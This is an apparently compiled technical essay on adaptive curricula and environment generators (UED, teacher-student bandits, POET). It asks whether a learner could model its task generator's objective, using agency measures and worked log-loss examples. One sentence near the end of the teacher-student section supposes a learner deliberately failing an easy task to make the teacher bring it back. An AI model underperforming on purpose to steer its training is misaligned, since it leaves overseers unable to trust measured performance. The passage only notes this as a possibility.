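# Adaptive curricula and environment generators as designers that a learner may model

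## What it means for a learner to model the source of its tasks

An adaptive curriculum is a sequence of training tasks chosen according to how the learner has done so far. Machine-learning researchers use such curricula because practice at the wrong level teaches little. For example, a program can repeatedly fail at mazes that are far too hard, or keep solving the same easy one, without improving. Writing a good sequence by hand is slow, so developers give the job to a second system, the generator, which chooses or builds each task based on the learner's results. In unsupervised environment design (UED), a branch of this work, developers specify only what may vary, such as where a maze's walls stand, and the generator chooses the details of each task.

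Most learners train on the tasks they are given without modelling the source. But the source follows a rule, often one that maximises some quantity. Suppose a learner has just failed three jumping tasks and expects a fourth. It could have made this prediction by counting past tasks, by learning that failure leads to more tasks of the same kind, or by representing what the generator is optimising. This raises two independent questions: whether the third method ever predicts better than the other two, and whether ordinary training would produce such a representation.

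### The loop and its vocabulary

Training runs in rounds. The generator supplies some levels, a level being one fully specified task such as one particular maze. The learner acts in them, and the training algorithm adjusts the learner's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Then the generator revises its choice of levels. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, write the two updates as a pair:

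wₖ₊₁ = U(wₖ; Dₖ)

pₖ₊₁ = C(pₖ, Hₖ₊₁)

Here wₖ denotes the weights in round k, Dₖ the data from that round, pₖ the probability distribution over levels, and H the record of the learner's results so far. U is the learning algorithm and C is the curriculum rule. Because H depends on the learner, the same rule C can produce different sequences of levels for different learners. A good forecast of the next task therefore requires some description of both the learner and the generator, except under domain randomisation, which draws levels from a fixed distribution.

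Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. The learner's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. The learner's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Often the learner observes only part of the state of its world, and the problem is then called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) gives the example of a driving program that has cameras and sensors but no live picture of the whole city.

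*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) adds to the POMDP a set Θ of free parameters, which the developer leaves open for a generator to set. The result is an underspecified POMDP, ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩, made up of actions, observations, free parameters, states, a transition function, an observation function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function takes the parameters as an input, so they affect what each action does. In a maze, Θ covers the positions of the walls and goal, and fixing them gives a level. The parameters may also change between time steps, for instance when they describe forces pushing on a simulated robot.

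In this notation a generator is a map from policies to distributions over levels, Λ: Π → Δ(Θᵀ), where Π is the set of possible policies and Θᵀ is the set of parameter sequences over T time steps. Domain randomisation is a constant map that gives every policy the same uniform distribution. A minimax adversary maps each policy to the level where that policy gets the least reward. Dennis and colleagues report that neither works well in mazes, because random placement seldom produces structured walls and the adversary has an incentive to put the goal out of reach. The map takes a whole policy, but a working generator usually gets far less information. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), the teacher receives only the student's score on the task just set, not the student's weights.

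Regret is the usual way out of the sealed-maze problem. It is the best return achievable on a level minus the return the learner gets there:

regret(π, θ) = V_θ(π*) − V_θ(π)

where V_θ is expected return on level θ and π* is the best policy for that level. If the best policy earns 0.9 and the learner 0.3, regret is 0.6. If the goal is out of reach, both earn 0 and so regret is 0, which leaves a regret-maximising generator no reason to build such a level. There is also a theoretical attraction. Suppose learner and generator reach an equilibrium, a state in which neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Then the learner must be able to solve every solvable level, a result that *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) cites as the reason most of the field maximises regret.

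The best achievable return is usually unknown, so generators use substitutes for it. PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, uses the return of a second learner. Positive value loss adds up the cases in which the learner did better than it had estimated. Maximum Monte Carlo compares the learner with the highest return it has reached on that level. For tasks that end in success or failure, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability, which favours levels that the learner solves some of the time. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero when the learner always succeeds or always fails.

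### Three ways to predict the next task

A frequency model predicts the next task from how often each kind has appeared. A reaction model predicts it from the learner's recent results, using a rule that assumes no goal. An objective model assumes that the generator is optimising some quantity and predicts the task that would help optimise it now.

The three models can be impossible to tell apart on a fixed stream of tasks. For example, an invented generator might set two kinds of task, jumps and mazes, with jumps making up nine tasks in ten, for a learner that stays worse at jumps for a long stretch. The frequency model gives jumps a probability of 0.9 because that is their share of past tasks. The reaction model predicts that the generator will pick the kind with the lower score nine times in ten. The objective model assumes that the generator aims for the largest improvement in the learner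 and errs one time in ten, so it also gives jumps a probability of 0.9, because the weaker skill has more room to improve. Log loss, the penalty for a forecast, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, measured in nats. Each model's log loss averages 0.33 nats per task, against 0.69 for a forecast that gives each kind a probability of 0.5.

Suppose the learner gets good at jumps, so that mazes become its weak spot and the generator switches to them. The frequency model still predicts jumps, and its loss is about 2.08 nats per task until its counts catch up. The other two models have the same loss as before, but their predictions would differ if the developers added climbs that no policy can complete. The learner would score lowest on climbs, so the reaction model would predict climbs, whereas the objective model would predict mazes, because practicing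 an impossible task produces no improvement.

| Average log loss per task, in nats | Weak spot stays on jumps | Just after it moves to mazes | Climbs added; generator seeks improvement | Climbs added; generator serves the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency model | 0.33 | 2.08 | no count for climbs yet | no count for climbs yet |
| Reaction model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.85 | 0.39 |
| Objective model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 2.85 |

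The last two columns are mirror images. Attributing a goal pays off if the generator really does re-optimise when the situation changes, and it costs just as much if the generator is a simple rule that merely looked purposeful under the old conditions. Nothing in the earlier stream could have settled which it was. (The figures assume that each model spreads its leftover tenth evenly over the other two kinds of task.)

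A learner that correctly attributes a goal to the source of its tasks may still be unable to derive a unique prediction from it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an observer who watches a competent agent in one environment and wants to predict its behaviour in another. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned the exact effect of each. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models that the AI might have match every past observation equally well. Under one, the second treatment now succeeds for 80% of patients and the first for 20%. Under the other, the first succeeds for 80% and the second for 40%. The AI has the same goal in both cases but makes the opposite choice. Bellot and colleagues also derive when an observer can rule out at least one action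 after such a change, which depends on how common the new circumstances already were in the old data. A learner watching a generator is in much the same position, because the generator's choice depends on its estimate of what the learner can do, and the learner may not be able to see that estimate.

Correctly naming the generator's objective is also hard. Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran Prioritized Level Replay, a generator that stores levels and replays those with a high positive value loss, on a family of physics tasks called Kinetix. In the most complex of three configurations, it kept giving high priority to levels with both low learnability and a low solve rate. A learner that expected levels it could currently learn from would have misjudged its curriculum. Expecting levels with high positive value loss would have been accurate, but that objective is hard to distinguish from a reaction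 rule with an unusual input.

A rich enough reaction model can be a strong competitor to a model of goals. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write many short Python programs that might explain an agent's behaviour, then weighted them by Bayes' rule. It compared them with other methods, including AutoToM, which infers goals and beliefs and predicts the action that fits them. In one experiment, each method was given 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour in a grid world and had to predict its next 10 actions in a different layout. The programs transferred better than any of the alternatives, with no refitting. They also gave the best predictions for human players and simulated household robots. These results count only partly against modelling goals. Ten handwritten scripts produced the behaviour in the transfer test, which favours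 a method that represents behaviour as scripts, and some of those scripts searched for a target, so the programs can themselves contain goals. On goal-directed tasks such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, human forecasters still did much better than the programs.

### Two formal tests

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. Two groups at least partly based at DeepMind have turned that idea into a calculation.

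The earlier is the work of Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a system in two ways. A device is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. An agent is whatever would act, with some rate of error, to maximise a given utility function. Each description comes as a mixture: a large set of candidate devices, or of candidate goals, with a prior weight on every member. With equal prior odds on the two mixtures, Bayes' rule gives

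P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that the agent mixture gives to the observed outputs and M_d the probability under the device mixture. Simple descriptions can have larger prior weights, so an elaborate device has to fit the data much better than a simple goal in order to win.

The method is of little use for their thermostat, which can be described as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). The two descriptions are about equally short and predict the same behaviour, so the evidence leaves the odds roughly unchanged. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground does not explain why the path is a parabola. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is simpler to describe as an agent, because its goal fits in a few words,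 while a device description would be a vast list of arbitrary-looking weights.

Orseau and colleagues tried the calculation on a triangle moving about a grid with four coloured balloons. A device could react to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 contexts and about 10¹⁴ possible deterministic devices. An agent's goal could be any of the four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device mixture had a total log loss of 18.01 nats and the agent mixture 37.48. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the losses were 18.16 for devices and 11.31 for agents, and that difference of 6.85 nats means odds of more than 900 to 1 for the agent. In another run, the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The mixture of agents with a single lasting goal had a loss of 92.14 nats, against 64.49 for devices, but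 allowing goals to switch reduced the agent mixture's loss to 30.30. So if a generator changed its objective partway through training, an observer whose hypotheses left out goal switches could easily mistake it for a device.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this test considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happened to block a pipe perfectly would score as though it were optimising the flow. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects on the world. An existing thermostat would behave the same way if its heater were swapped for a cooler, so on this definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one. Similarly, training a neural network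 in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the policy is fixed once training ends. The same distinction applies to generators. If a generator is itself a network still in training, it will change when its levels stop having their usual effect, and an objective model can predict that change. If it is a hand-written scoring rule, it will stay as written, and the purpose belongs to the person who wrote it.

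The second test puts the gain from a goal on a scale. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given utility function they consider the most random policy that reaches each possible level of expected utility, which covers every degree of competence from hopeless to perfect. They then pick the policy from this family that best predicts the observed behaviour, and subtract what a uniformly random forecast would have scored:

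MEG = max over the family of E[ln π(action) − ln(1/n)]

with n the number of available actions and the gains summed over all decisions.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row, with cheese to the left or right at equal odds, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy in the family also goes to the cheese 80% of the time, so its expected log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss, the figure is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG with respect to cheese is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because MEG measures how well the utility function predicts behaviour, regardless of whether the mouse seeks or avoids the cheese.

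MEG compares a goal with chance, which is too weak a baseline here because a learner has better ways to forecast its tasks. The mouse in the example goes left half the time, so a frequency model scores no better than chance. But a reaction model, "step towards the cheese eight times in ten", scores −0.50, exactly as well as the goal. It gains the full 0.19 nats over chance without attributing any goal to the mouse.

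A change in the environment can reveal the difference between a reaction model and an objective model. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands on ice and sometimes slides the opposite way from its step. If the ice becomes so slick that most steps carry the mouse backwards, and the mouse has had time to learn this, it should step away from the cheese in order to reach it. If it does so 80% of the time, the old reaction rule has a log loss of 1.33 nats per decision, while an objective model that accounts for the ice still has a loss of 0.50. For a generator, the useful measure is the log loss of the best reaction model minus that of the objective model, with both fitted to the same past tasks and scored on later ones, preferably after something has changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG is valid only for the conditions under which the behaviour occurred, and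 leave the study of interventions to future work. Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, which a learner in the middle of training generally cannot do with its generator.

### Is the goal in the generator or in the observer?

Two papers question whether such measurements capture a real property of the system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a score like MEG measures only how well the observer's chosen model fits the system. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Each possibility gives a different utility function, and the data seldom show which is correct. They also point out that the mathematics assumes a single agent in a world with no other agents. With two mice that respond to each other, the causal diagram contains loops and the calculation soon becomes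 intractable. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion within reinforcement learning. Every system with outputs can be described as goal-directed in some way. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of 20 degrees, and a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

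Most of this seems right, but it is less of a problem here than it would be for a theory of minds. A learner that forecasts its next task has already chosen a frame in which the inputs are its own results, the outputs are tasks, and forecasts are scored by log loss. Whether the generator "really" has a goal does not affect that score. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible principle for choosing a frame, and Rajcic and Søgaard are open to goal measures as practical tools so long as their users state their assumptions up front. Unlike researchers who study mice, those who study generators also have the source code, so they can look up what quantity the generator computes and check an attribution against it.

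Mutual influence is a greater concern, since the learner and generator influence each other by design. But they take turns, and the generator's next choice depends on results that already exist, so the learner can forecast one step ahead without solving the whole game. Forecasting many steps ahead is harder because what the learner learns in the meantime will change the results on which later choices depend.

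It is also unclear how specific a learner's model of the designer's objective could be. "Maximise regret" and "maximise positive value loss" may both fit the same thousand levels, and the learner can't see the designer's code to tell which objective produced them.

Rajcic and Søgaard are pessimistic about finding out whether a learner contains a model of the source of its tasks by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tested whether a classifier could tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance, although they admit the fault may lie with the kind of classifier they used. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success by combining behavioural tests with an analysis of activations, the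 signals inside a network as it runs. They placed an open-weight language model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a grid world with a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no statistically significant difference to its performance. But the model picked up a key that opened nothing in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards that key. The researchers also recovered a coarse map from the activations, which included the positions of the model and the goal. The study examined the agent's own goal, so it offers no evidence about whether learners model a generator. It does show a workable way to look for such a model, by changing the situation in controlled ways, observing the behaviour and checking the internals against it.

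### Where such a model could sit, and what to ask of each generator

A learner could store a model of its generator in its weights or in its memory of recent tasks, and the location limits what kind of model it can be. Weights change slowly, over many levels, so they can capture lasting patterns in the generator, such as a tendency to put goals behind long walls, but they lag when the generator changes. Memory updates faster. Samvelyan notes that learners with a partial view can benefit from conditioning on their whole past trajectory, typically through a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from step to step. If that summary persists from one level to the next, the learner can register that it has just failed four icy levels out of five and expect more ice, without any change to its weights.

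If a learner's memory resets at the end of every level, it loses the recent results that reaction and objective models both need as input. It is left with something close to a frequency model, unless its weights happen to carry a trace of its current competence. The natural arrangement would be to store a rule or an objective in the weights and the recent results in memory. Whether training gives a learner any reason to develop this arrangement is a separate problem, involving memory and credit across tasks.

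Generators differ enough that no general answer will cover them, so it is worth putting the same four questions to each.

1. What does the generator respond to? Domain randomisation responds to nothing, and a frequency model captures all there is to know about it. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* the input is a single score. The less a generator takes in, the fewer facts a reaction model has to track.

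2. What does it optimise? The answer has to come from the quantity the generator computes, which may be a poor stand-in for the one its developers had in mind. The teacher just mentioned gets its reward from the change in the student's score on a task since the last time that task came up.

3. What can the learner observe? It may or may not have access to its past tasks, its own results and the parameters of the current level. Samvelyan points out that one can include the parameters in the learner's observations, which turns the problem into what the literature calls a contextual Markov decision process. In that case the generator's choice of level is in plain view from the first step.

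4. What would a model of the generator gain the learner? A gain in nats becomes a gain in return only if the better forecast changes what the learner does. That can happen when the forecast fills in facts about the current level that the learner cannot see, or when its actions now affect which levels it gets later and it has a stake in those. A learner that sees the whole level and earns its reward there and then could have a perfect model of its generator and do no better for it.

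## A teacher that follows the learning curve: teacher-student curriculum learning

One of the simplest adaptive generators tracks the learner's scores and assigns more of whichever task has the fastest-changing score. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, by Matiisen, Oliver, Cohen and Schulman, describes this generator and calls it a teacher. Many later generators use a version of its rule. The rule is simple enough that one can calculate what a learner would gain by treating the teacher as having a goal.

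### How the teacher chooses

The method treats each task as an arm of a multi-armed bandit. The name comes from slot machines: a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the coins between trying them all and playing the best one so far. Here, pulling an arm means training the learner on one task. The payout to the teacher is the change in the learner's score since that task last came up:

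r = x_now − x_before

If accuracy on two-digit sums was 0.40 last time and is 0.55 now, the teacher receives 0.15. Single scores are noisy, so the teacher keeps a running average Q for each task:

Q_new = αr + (1 − α)Q_old

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old changes fade. The teacher can then pick the task with the largest average most of the time and a random task otherwise, or it can draw from a softmax, which turns the averages into probabilities:

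p(task i) = exp(|Qᵢ|/τ) / Σⱼ exp(|Qⱼ|/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the teacher favours the largest average. Matiisen and colleagues set α to 0.1 and τ to 0.0004. At that temperature, if two averages differ by 0.002, the teacher is about 150 times as likely to choose the task with the larger one.

The formula takes the absolute value of Q to deal with forgetting. A learner that spends all its time on long sums may get worse at short ones, which makes Q for short sums negative. A teacher that used Q itself would then avoid short sums, but the absolute value makes it return to them. In the addition experiments, using the absolute value improved almost every version of the method.

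The researchers ideally wanted the teacher to maximise its total reward over training. The changes in score on each task add up, so if scores start at zero, this total equals the sum of the learner's final scores. Learning to maximise it would take many complete training runs, and they wanted to train the learner only once, so they settled for a heuristic. Their other versions keep the heuristic but measure progress differently, for example by fitting a line through the last few scores on a task.

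### The 2017 experiments

In the addition experiment, a small recurrent network received two decimal numbers separated by a plus sign and output their sum. The tasks differed in the maximum number of digits, up to nine. At each training step, the teacher set the proportion of each task among 40,960 sums, then received the network's accuracy on every task. Each method was run three times and judged by the number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy. Versions that used the absolute value beat both uniform sampling and the best published hand-made curriculum. When the two numbers could differ in length, most of the advantage disappeared. Uniform sampling was competitive, and a hand-made curriculum was hard to beat.

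The Minecraft experiment used five kinds of maze, from a single room with a target to four rooms with lava and walls between them. The learner earned 1,000 points for reaching the target and lost 1,000 for dying in lava or running out of time. It made no progress when trained only on the hardest maze, and slow progress when trained on a uniform mix. The teacher did about as well as a hand-tuned schedule of two million steps. There were three runs per method, and the researchers discarded some failed runs, so the results are weak evidence of how reliable the method is.

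### Later learning-progress teachers

*Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to tasks described by continuous numbers, such as the height and spacing of stumps on a running track. Its teacher, ALP-GMM, compares each new score with the score on the most similar earlier track. It groups its last 250 results into clusters and samples mostly from those where scores are changing most. With a standard two-legged walker, its learners mastered an average of 39.6% of the test tracks, against 18.2% for learners trained on random tracks. Random tracks worked just as well with a four-legged walker.

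Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent to obtain any of 107 Minecraft items on request (*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, 2021). When the teacher counted only gains, the agent repeatedly forgot and rediscovered a large share of the items. When the teacher also counted losses, the agent avoided these cycles and learned to obtain 82 items, compared with 17 under uniform sampling. Part of that gap comes from an exploration bonus that the uniform baseline lacked, and each figure comes from a single run.

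*Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Li and Hutter, 2026) again uses the signed change in reward instead of its absolute value. Its teacher trained a four-legged robot on 600 combinations of speed, turning rate and terrain, choosing among them with a softmax over the latest change. The robot reached an 80% success rate within 1,500 training iterations, while most of the alternatives did not reach that rate in 3,000. In simpler experiments, an absolute-value teacher did worse because scores on hard tasks swung widely early in training and the teacher favored tasks with large swings.

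Language-model developers have adopted the same bandit. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) uses groups of questions, sorted by the number of reasoning steps, as the arms. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) kept the running average and the softmax but changed the bandit's reward to the average absolute advantage, a measure of how far the reward for each answer lies from the mean for that problem. With right-or-wrong answers, this equals 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate, so, like learnability, it peaks at p = 0.5. On the hardest Countdown number puzzles, which were absent from training, the method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 0.479 under random ordering to 0.542, but a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with it.

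These teachers are all designed for fast learning, but they can respond to the same learner in opposite ways. If a learner is stuck at a 50% success rate on a task, the teacher of Chen and colleagues gives that task top priority, while a teacher that tracks score changes soon gives it low priority.

### Forecasting the next of three tasks

Suppose that the tasks are one-digit, two-digit and three-digit sums, with average changes of 0.02, 0.15 and 0.00, and that τ is 0.05. Dividing by τ gives 0.4, 3 and 0. The exponentials are 1.49, 20.09 and 1, which add up to 22.58, so the probabilities are about 0.07, 0.89 and 0.04. A learner that used these as its forecast would have an average log loss of

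−(0.066 ln 0.066 + 0.890 ln 0.890 + 0.044 ln 0.044) ≈ 0.42 nats

against ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for a uniform guess.

Now the learner begins to forget one-digit sums, and its score on them falls by 0.20. The change on two-digit sums shrinks to 0.02. For simplicity, let α be 1, so that each average is just the latest change. The averages then have sizes 0.20, 0.02 and 0.00, and the teacher returns to one-digit sums with a probability of about 0.96.

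A learner could explain this with a reaction model, "it picks the task with the largest recent change", or with an objective model, "its goal is learning progress". To forecast with the objective model, the learner has to specify how the teacher estimates progress. The teacher estimates it from the size of recent changes, so both models give the same probabilities before and after the forgetting. As with the thermostat of Orseau and colleagues, the evidence favours neither description.

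| Average log loss, in nats | Learner improving at two-digit sums | Learner forgetting one-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Frequency model, from counts before the forgetting | 0.42 | 2.66 |
| "It picks the largest recent change" | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| "It wants learning progress", meaning change of either sign | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| "It wants improvement", judged by the recent trend | 0.42 | 4.74 |

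The last row shows how a reasonable-sounding goal can lead to a wrong prediction. A learner who expected the teacher to seek improvement, judged by the recent trend, would predict that it would drop one-digit sums. That prediction would be right for the teacher built by Li and colleagues, which would set them less than 1% of the time. The learner could correct the prediction by adding that the teacher expects forgotten skills to come back quickly with practice, but that would only restate the absolute-value rule.

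The rule also leads to behavior that few people would predict from a goal. With α at 0.1, a single fall of 0.20 moves the average for one-digit sums from 0.02 to −0.002. This is closer to zero, so the first sign of forgetting slightly lowers the task's priority, and only further falls raise it again. In the version of the method that scores one task at a time, the teacher can't detect a fall until it happens to set that task again.

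The designers' actual objective was the sum of final scores. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, give three conditions that together make training on the task with the fastest expected progress optimal for this objective: all tasks matter equally, practice on one does not immediately affect scores on the others, and practice now does not change how much the learner can gain later. Recent progress must also be a good enough guide to upcoming progress. A neural network that shares its weights across tasks will usually violate the second condition, because an update for one task alters its behaviour on the rest.

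When the conditions fail, the teacher still follows its rule, so forecasts that assume it pursues its designers' objective become less accurate. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (Willems, Lahlou and Bengio, 2020) describes two such situations, using an easy task and a harder one that builds on it. At the start, the learner scores nothing on either task, both averages are zero, and the teacher spends half its time on the harder task, which the learner can't yet begin to learn. Later, the learner has nearly mastered the easy task, but its score is still creeping up, so the teacher mostly stays there. In both situations, a learner that expected the teacher to choose tasks to achieve mastery would be wrong.

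### What happens when the teacher or its tasks change

An objective model can predict the teacher less well than a reaction model even under new conditions, where it might have had an advantage. Suppose that developers add a fourth task, multiplying by ten, to the original example, and that the learner would improve at it by 0.30 with a little practice. If the learner has this information, and assumes that the teacher has it too and that the teacher's objective is progress, it will predict that the teacher chooses the new task with a probability of about 0.95. But the basic version of the teacher starts every untried task at Q = 0, so the true probability is 0.04. The objective model's average log loss is 3.22 nats, against 0.58 for a reaction model that includes the starting value.

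Another version of the teacher in the same paper gives the opposite result. It chooses a task by sampling from each task's recent changes in accuracy, and it treats an untried task as if it had just produced a change of 1, which is larger than any ordinary change. This teacher would therefore immediately set multiplication by ten, or a task that nobody could learn. The starting value is an arbitrary detail of the code that a learner couldn't work out from the goal.

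One can also change the effect of practice, which is the kind of intervention Kenton and colleagues use to identify agents. If practising two-digit sums stopped having any effect, their average would decay to zero and the teacher would move on, so it adapts to some changes in the consequences of its choices. But if practice began to do harm and the average settled at −0.15, the teacher would still set two-digit sums with a probability of 0.89. The only goal that fits both cases is to cause large changes in the score, which just restates the teacher's rule.

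The objective model is more promising when the teacher can estimate progress on tasks it has never set. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on goals written in plain English, such as growing a plant or raising an animal in a small text world. Their teacher predicts the learner's success from the wording of the goal, so it can generalise to similar goals. On unseen goals its predictions were off by 0.11 on average, against 0.53 for a tracker that keeps a separate record for each goal and assumes zero for new ones. In one test, the researchers replaced every goal while the learner was improving at raising carnivores, and the teacher continued with the new carnivore goals. A learner that expected the teacher to set whatever the learner was getting better at would have predicted this well, while a rule tied to individual goals would have had no data on the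 new ones. However, a reaction rule that grouped similar goals would also have done well.

Pappalardo and colleagues built a teacher that is more clearly directed at a goal. Before training, a language model estimates which of 256 goals in the game Craftax would help with which others, and the teacher then favours progress on goals that help with a chosen target. When the target was to hold 64 pieces of wood, the teacher concentrated on smaller amounts of wood while success at 64 was still zero. A learner that knew the target could have predicted this, and a different sequence for a different target, such as placing a furnace. On the furnace target, the learner reached 79% success with this teacher, against 0% with one that used learning progress alone.

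### What the trained network can observe

The addition network receives only the characters of one sum. The Minecraft network receives a colour image of 40 by 30 pixels and has an LSTM layer, a form of recurrent memory. Neither network receives its past scores or the teacher's running averages. If the developers clear the LSTM's memory between mazes, as is common practice, the Minecraft network keeps little more than a frequency model in its weights.

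Later learners are in a similar position. The two-legged walker trained by Portelas and colleagues gets 24 numbers describing distances to obstacles, the motion of its body and joints, and whether each foot touches the ground. The robot's inputs include its commanded speed, and the Craftax learner's include a numerical encoding of its goal. These inputs help identify the current task but not why the teacher chose it. *MAGELLAN* comes closest to giving the learner that information, because the learner and the teacher's predictor start as copies of the same language model. But each copy has its own trained add-on weights, so the learner has no direct access to the predictor's estimates.

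None of these experiments tested whether the learner had formed a model of the teacher, and there was little reason for it to form one. The addition network receives each problem in full, so predicting the next one would not improve its answers. In the mazes, knowing what usually lies beyond the first room might help, but the learner could get most of that from how often each task appears. A learner could in principle bring back an easy task by failing it on purpose, but it would need a memory that spans tasks and an objective that depends on which tasks come later.

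## Environments produced by mutation and selection: POET

Teachers that follow learning curves choose among kinds of task that developers defined in advance. The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, instead makes new tasks by copying old ones with small random changes and keeping some of the copies. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) drew on natural evolution, which produces both problems, such as reaching the leaves of trees, and solutions, such as giraffes.

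POET changes its tasks at random and filters out the changes that suit its current learners badly. No part of it estimates what a learner would gain from a task. Its tasks still get harder as its learners improve, which looks like the work of a designer who wants them to improve. This raises the question of whether a learner would forecast its tasks better by attributing a purpose to the process.

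### How the algorithm works

In POET, the learners are two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional world, and the levels are obstacle courses. POET keeps a population of pairs, each with one course and one walker that practises on it. The first pair is flat ground and an untrained walker. A short list of numbers describes each course: the roughness of the ground, the ranges of stump heights and gap widths, and the height and number of any steps. A stored random seed fixes the exact layout.

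Walkers earn points for moving forward and lose 100 if they fall. They learn through evolution strategies, a method that tests 512 slightly altered copies of a walker's weights and shifts the weights towards the copies that scored best. A terrain counts as solved when its walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

Every so often, POET adds terrains to the population:

1. It finds the terrains whose walkers score at least 200. Only these can have children.
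2. It creates 512 children by picking parents at random and changing some of their numbers, for example by adding 0.2 to the maximum stump height or subtracting 0.2 from it.
3. It tests a copy of the parent's walker on each child terrain and discards the child if the score is below 50 or above 300.
4. It ranks the remaining children by novelty.
5. It works down the ranking, looking for the best available walker for each child and applying the filter again, until it has admitted its quota. If the population is now too large, it retires the oldest terrains.

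Novelty is the average distance between a terrain's numbers and those of the five most similar terrains in the population or the archive of retired ones:

N(e) = (1/5) Σⱼ ‖e − eⱼ‖

where e is the new terrain's list of numbers and the eⱼ are its five nearest neighbours. The paper is inconsistent about this step. Its pseudocode ranks the children by novelty, but its main text has POET admit the lowest-scoring ones first.

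POET also regularly tests its walkers on one another's terrains. If a walker from another terrain does better than the current one, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of it replaces the current walker. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to move in a crouch. POET copied it to a child terrain with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied that walker back to the flat ground, where it went on to score 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

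### Comparison with direct training

Wang and colleagues took five difficult terrains that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each. They ran the same learning method five times per terrain, for up to 16,000 steps. The best score on any terrain was 39.6, far below the 230 needed to solve it. The walkers typically learned to stop in front of a hard obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling.

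A stronger comparison used a hand-designed curriculum, which began with flat ground and raised the obstacles in small steps towards a target terrain. It ran for as many training steps as POET had used on the line of ancestors leading to that target. The researchers graded each terrain by how many of three thresholds it met: stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6 and roughness of at least 4.5. The curriculum often solved terrains that met one threshold, but fell well short on those that met two or three. When the researchers switched off transfers, POET solved no terrain that met all three.

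These comparisons favour POET somewhat, because every target was a terrain that it had already solved. They show that POET's indirect training can solve terrains that direct training can't, but not that it could solve a terrain someone else had chosen. The training budget also did not count the training spent on branches of POET's search that did not lead to the target.

### What Enhanced POET changed

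The original novelty measure works only if a few numbers can describe every terrain. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with a measure based on how the walkers perform. It runs every current and archived walker on each terrain, limits extreme scores, and ranks the walkers. Two terrains are far apart if the walkers rank differently on them.

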